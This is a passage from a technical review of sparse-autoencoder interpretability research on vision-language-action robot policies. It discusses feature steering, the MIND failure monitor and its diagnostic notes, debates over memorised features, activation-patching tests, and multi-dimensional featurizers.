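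The same test gave the opposite result on π0.5. Holding the "+x" feature at a high value reduced the share of steps in the +x direction from 36 to 6 per cent, whereas random features gave 48 per cent. Directions learned from labels had the same problem, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. They argue that the name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. But by their own description, steering confirms a feature's name when the output changes as expected from that name, which did not happen here. An engineer may therefore be able to predict a movement correctly from a feature but get the wrong movement when using that feature for control.

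### From an alarm to a diagnosis

MIND also uses the named features to detect failures. For each feature, it records whether the feature is on, how often it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. Like SAFE, MIND learns from successful and failed runs to turn these numbers into a failure score. It raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames.

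The table compares this score with one that uses all the activations, most of which have no name. The false-alarm figures are shares of successful runs.

| Test | AUROC, named features | AUROC, all activations | False alarms, named features | False alarms, all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3% | 2% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 | 5% | 7% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% | 7% |
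| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3% | 6% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 | 2% | 3% |
| π0.5 on a real arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5 on a real arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% | 13% |

Ahmed and colleagues describe the π0.5 result in simulation as a tie. Halving the false alarms is also a smaller gain than it sounds, since across 88 successful runs it means about three false alarms instead of five. More usefully, restricting the monitor to named features reduced its accuracy little or not at all. Those features also gave an earlier warning on π0.5, typically 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25.

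On the real arm, neither method was reliably better than chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so there was little of the failure to detect. Averaging three versions of the named-feature score raised the AUROC for the pot and lid to 0.84. The averaged score detected 8 of 11 failures and gave one false alarm in 8 successful runs.

A named score can also explain the alarm. Suppose the gripper closes just short of a bowl. Someone watching cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, MIND reports an "early closure decision". If both features are on, a "poor estimation of the bowl position" is the better explanation.

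To find the concepts behind an alarm, MIND calculates how much each concept moved the score away from its average in successful runs. If the score is a weighted sum, these contributions add up exactly to the total shift. The score for π0.5 in simulation came from a tree-based model, so it was not a weighted sum. A language model then turns the record of features into a short note.

The notes mostly match the record but often give the wrong type of failure. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89 per cent of the language model's answers about the grasp, hold, placement and motion matched the features, but the type of failure it gave matched the simulator's label in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right, so the language model was not the main problem. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which does not separate the stages of a task finely enough.

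Telling early closure from a misjudged position depends on a feature being off, which is weak evidence if the feature's recall is low. A feature for "gripper near bowl" with a recall of 20 per cent would be off in most cases where the policy represents the bowl as near. Using several features for the same concept would help if they fire in different cases. An engineer could test the diagnosis by keeping the closing feature at zero until the gripper reaches the bowl. If the grasp then succeeds, the early decision to close probably caused the failure. Ahmed and colleagues don't report repairing a grasp this way.

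### Are most features memorised?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that most of the features their SAEs extracted responded to particular training demonstrations rather than to general events such as grasping. They call these features memorised. A policy that mostly stores sequences from its training may fail when an object or a room looks different.

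Swann and colleagues classified features by how often each one switches on per episode, how long it stays on, how strongly it responds and in what share of episodes it appears. General features tend to switch on briefly in many episodes, while memorised ones stay on for long stretches of a few. They labelled some features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics and three others to compare VLA policies with models that also predict what will happen next.

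According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann's classifier rated at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. They argue that the result depends on how Swann and colleagues fitted and named the features.

| | Swann and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the SAE receives | the average of all vectors in a frame | each vector separately |
| Number of features | same as the length of the vector | four times the length of the vector |
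| How features get their meaning | a person inspects episodes | a fixed rule compares them with labelled concepts |
| Test of generality | statistics on the training episodes | precision and recall on new episodes |

The argument about averaging is plausible, because a signal at the few positions that encode the next action can disappear when averaged with hundreds of image patches. Grant and colleagues tested a narrower form of averaging, over the 50 action positions of π0.5. When they replaced the policy's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of the average, the policy's success rate was 3 per cent, compared with 81 per cent when the SAE reconstructed each position separately. Averaging made almost no difference to SmolVLA.

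But MIND's results are compatible with the claim that most features are memorised. At most 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features kept a name at new starting positions, which is also fewer than one in 200. The two groups measured different things, though. An unnamed feature is not necessarily memorised, because it may represent something general that is missing from the list of concepts. And a feature can keep its name in MIND by firing in only five new episodes, which might count as narrow under Swann's statistics.

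Ahmed and colleagues also changed the averaging, the number of features and the naming method at once. To find out which change matters, someone would have to train both kinds of SAE on the same activations and apply both tests to each.

Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small data sets increased memorisation, while larger and more varied data sets led to more general features. They could also use the general features to steer the robot in different tasks and scenes, so even by their account a policy contains some reusable skills.

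### Objects or remembered places

A feature named "gripper near bowl" might mean "gripper near the place where the bowl usually stood". Grant and colleagues point out that steering one feature cannot distinguish the two meanings, because the object and its place vary together in the training data. They describe a policy that puts a can of soup into a basket but drops it on the floor when someone moves the basket 5 cm to the left.

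The researchers recorded a policy's activations during task A and inserted them while its input came from task B. In π0.5, they replaced the activations in the last two layers of the action expert. Across 1,968 episodes, the arm followed task A's path 99.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 52 per cent for SmolVLA and 57 per cent for GR00T N1.5.

On a real arm, the researchers moved the object from task A by 10 to 15 cm before inserting the recorded activations. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements as fixed coordinates. This result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears to be, because a policy that had located the object correctly could also have turned its position into a movement by the last two layers, and replaying those layers would repeat that movement. Without the inserted activations,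 the arm did go to the object's new position.

In more direct tests of the instructions, they told π0.5 not to do a task, and it completed the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. A simple classifier could still identify the type of instruction from the policy's activations with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The policy therefore contains the information but often doesn't act on it, so reading a concept inside a network is not enough to explain its behaviour.

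Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of concept-task combinations, depending on the policy. Grant and colleagues think several features carry the same information, so the lack of an effect does not prove that the concept is unimportant.

### Starting from events

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) starts with moments when the arm's motion changes rather than with a list of concepts. The program approximates the hand's path with as few straight segments as possible within a set error, and treats the corners as possible events. It groups similar corners from repeated runs, then looks for features that spike, switch on or switch off at those moments.

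This avoids inspecting thousands of features manually, and the events do not depend on the SAE. But it misses anything that leaves the hand's path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

Jin and colleagues then scaled the chosen features up or down. In OpenVLA, suppressing individual features linked to events lowered the success rate. In π0.5, changing single features had little effect on the vision-language network, while the action expert failed when almost any set of highly ranked features was changed. If nearly every change breaks the policy, the failures are weak evidence of what a particular feature does.

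They also checked whether an SAE keeps the information a policy needs. OpenVLA normally succeeded in 68 per cent of runs, but it almost never succeeded when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations of an early or middle layer, even though the reconstruction captured 91 to 99.9 per cent of the variation. Because OpenVLA chooses among fixed movement values, a small error can change its choice, and further errors build up during the run. π0.5, which outputs continuous actions, still succeeded in at least 95 per cent of runs with reconstructed activations.

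Jin and colleagues avoid damaging the policy in this way by leaving the original activations in place and adding only the change that comes from the selected features. The policy keeps the information the SAE missed, but nobody can read that information.

### Features with several dimensions

An ordinary SAE feature has one activation, which suits a concept such as "gripper closed". A hand's position needs three coordinates, so an SAE may use many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead groups the activations into blocks. Each block switches on or off as a whole, and its values give the hand's position within the range the block covers.

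In one test, the policy MolmoAct2 had to reach for one of two objects. A program searched for the smallest set of features that would redirect the planned movement to the other object, then tested the same set on new scenes. The table gives the effect as a percentage of the effect of copying over the complete activations.

| Information changed | Blocks needed | Ordinary features needed | Effect with blocks | Effect with ordinary features |
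|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object named in the instruction | 2.2 | 3.5 | 84% | 82% |
| Appearance in the camera image | 20.4 | 36.3 | 85% | 97% |
| Location of the target | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99.7% | 98% |

An engineer has fewer blocks than ordinary features to inspect, but each block contains three numbers. Changing the object in the instruction took about 6.5 numbers with blocks and 3.5 with ordinary features. Blocks also did worse for the camera image. Their main advantage is that they keep related values together, so people don't have to work out afterwards which features describe the same quantity. In this test, the program compared planned movements but did not carry them out.

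The features can also help engineers find the training examples behind a behaviour. For a feature linked to recovering from mistakes, the program identified fewer than 1.4 per cent of the tokens in the fine-tuning data. Excluding those tokens from training removed the behaviour. The same approach might help engineers remove unwanted behaviours, though it could cause new problems if the feature also represents something useful.

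### What features add to an uncertainty score

Internal features and uncertainty scores could reveal different failures. If a policy closes its gripper too early in front of an ordinary bowl, a GP variance may stay low because the scene is familiar, but the features can still show that the gripper is about to close and that no grasp follows. An uncertainty score may rise at a glass door even if glass doors are missing from the list of concepts.

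Named features cover only part of a policy's computation because the SAE misses some of the information, most of its features have no name, and MIND reads only selected layers. For LingBot-VLA, Ahmed and colleagues left out the vision-language network because a linear probe could read only 7 of 21 concepts from it. Sampling whole runs, as RoCUS does, captures all of the robot's behavior but doesn't show the computation behind it.

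A feature's activation is not a probability, so doubling it does not make the concept twice as likely. How often the concept is present when the feature is active depends on how common the concept is, just as the share of correct alarms depends on how common failures are. A feature's name may therefore be reliable in one task but much less reliable in another where the concept is rarer.

There is also no good evidence yet that named features help operators make better decisions. Ahmed and colleagues compared their notes with the simulator's labels but did not test whether the notes helped anyone choose a repair. A wrong note could make the choice worse. For example, an operator who reads that the gripper closed too early might collect more grasping demonstrations when the real cause is a camera knocked out of place. A fair test would give some operators only the alarm and others the alarm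 with a note, then compare how often each group finds the cause.
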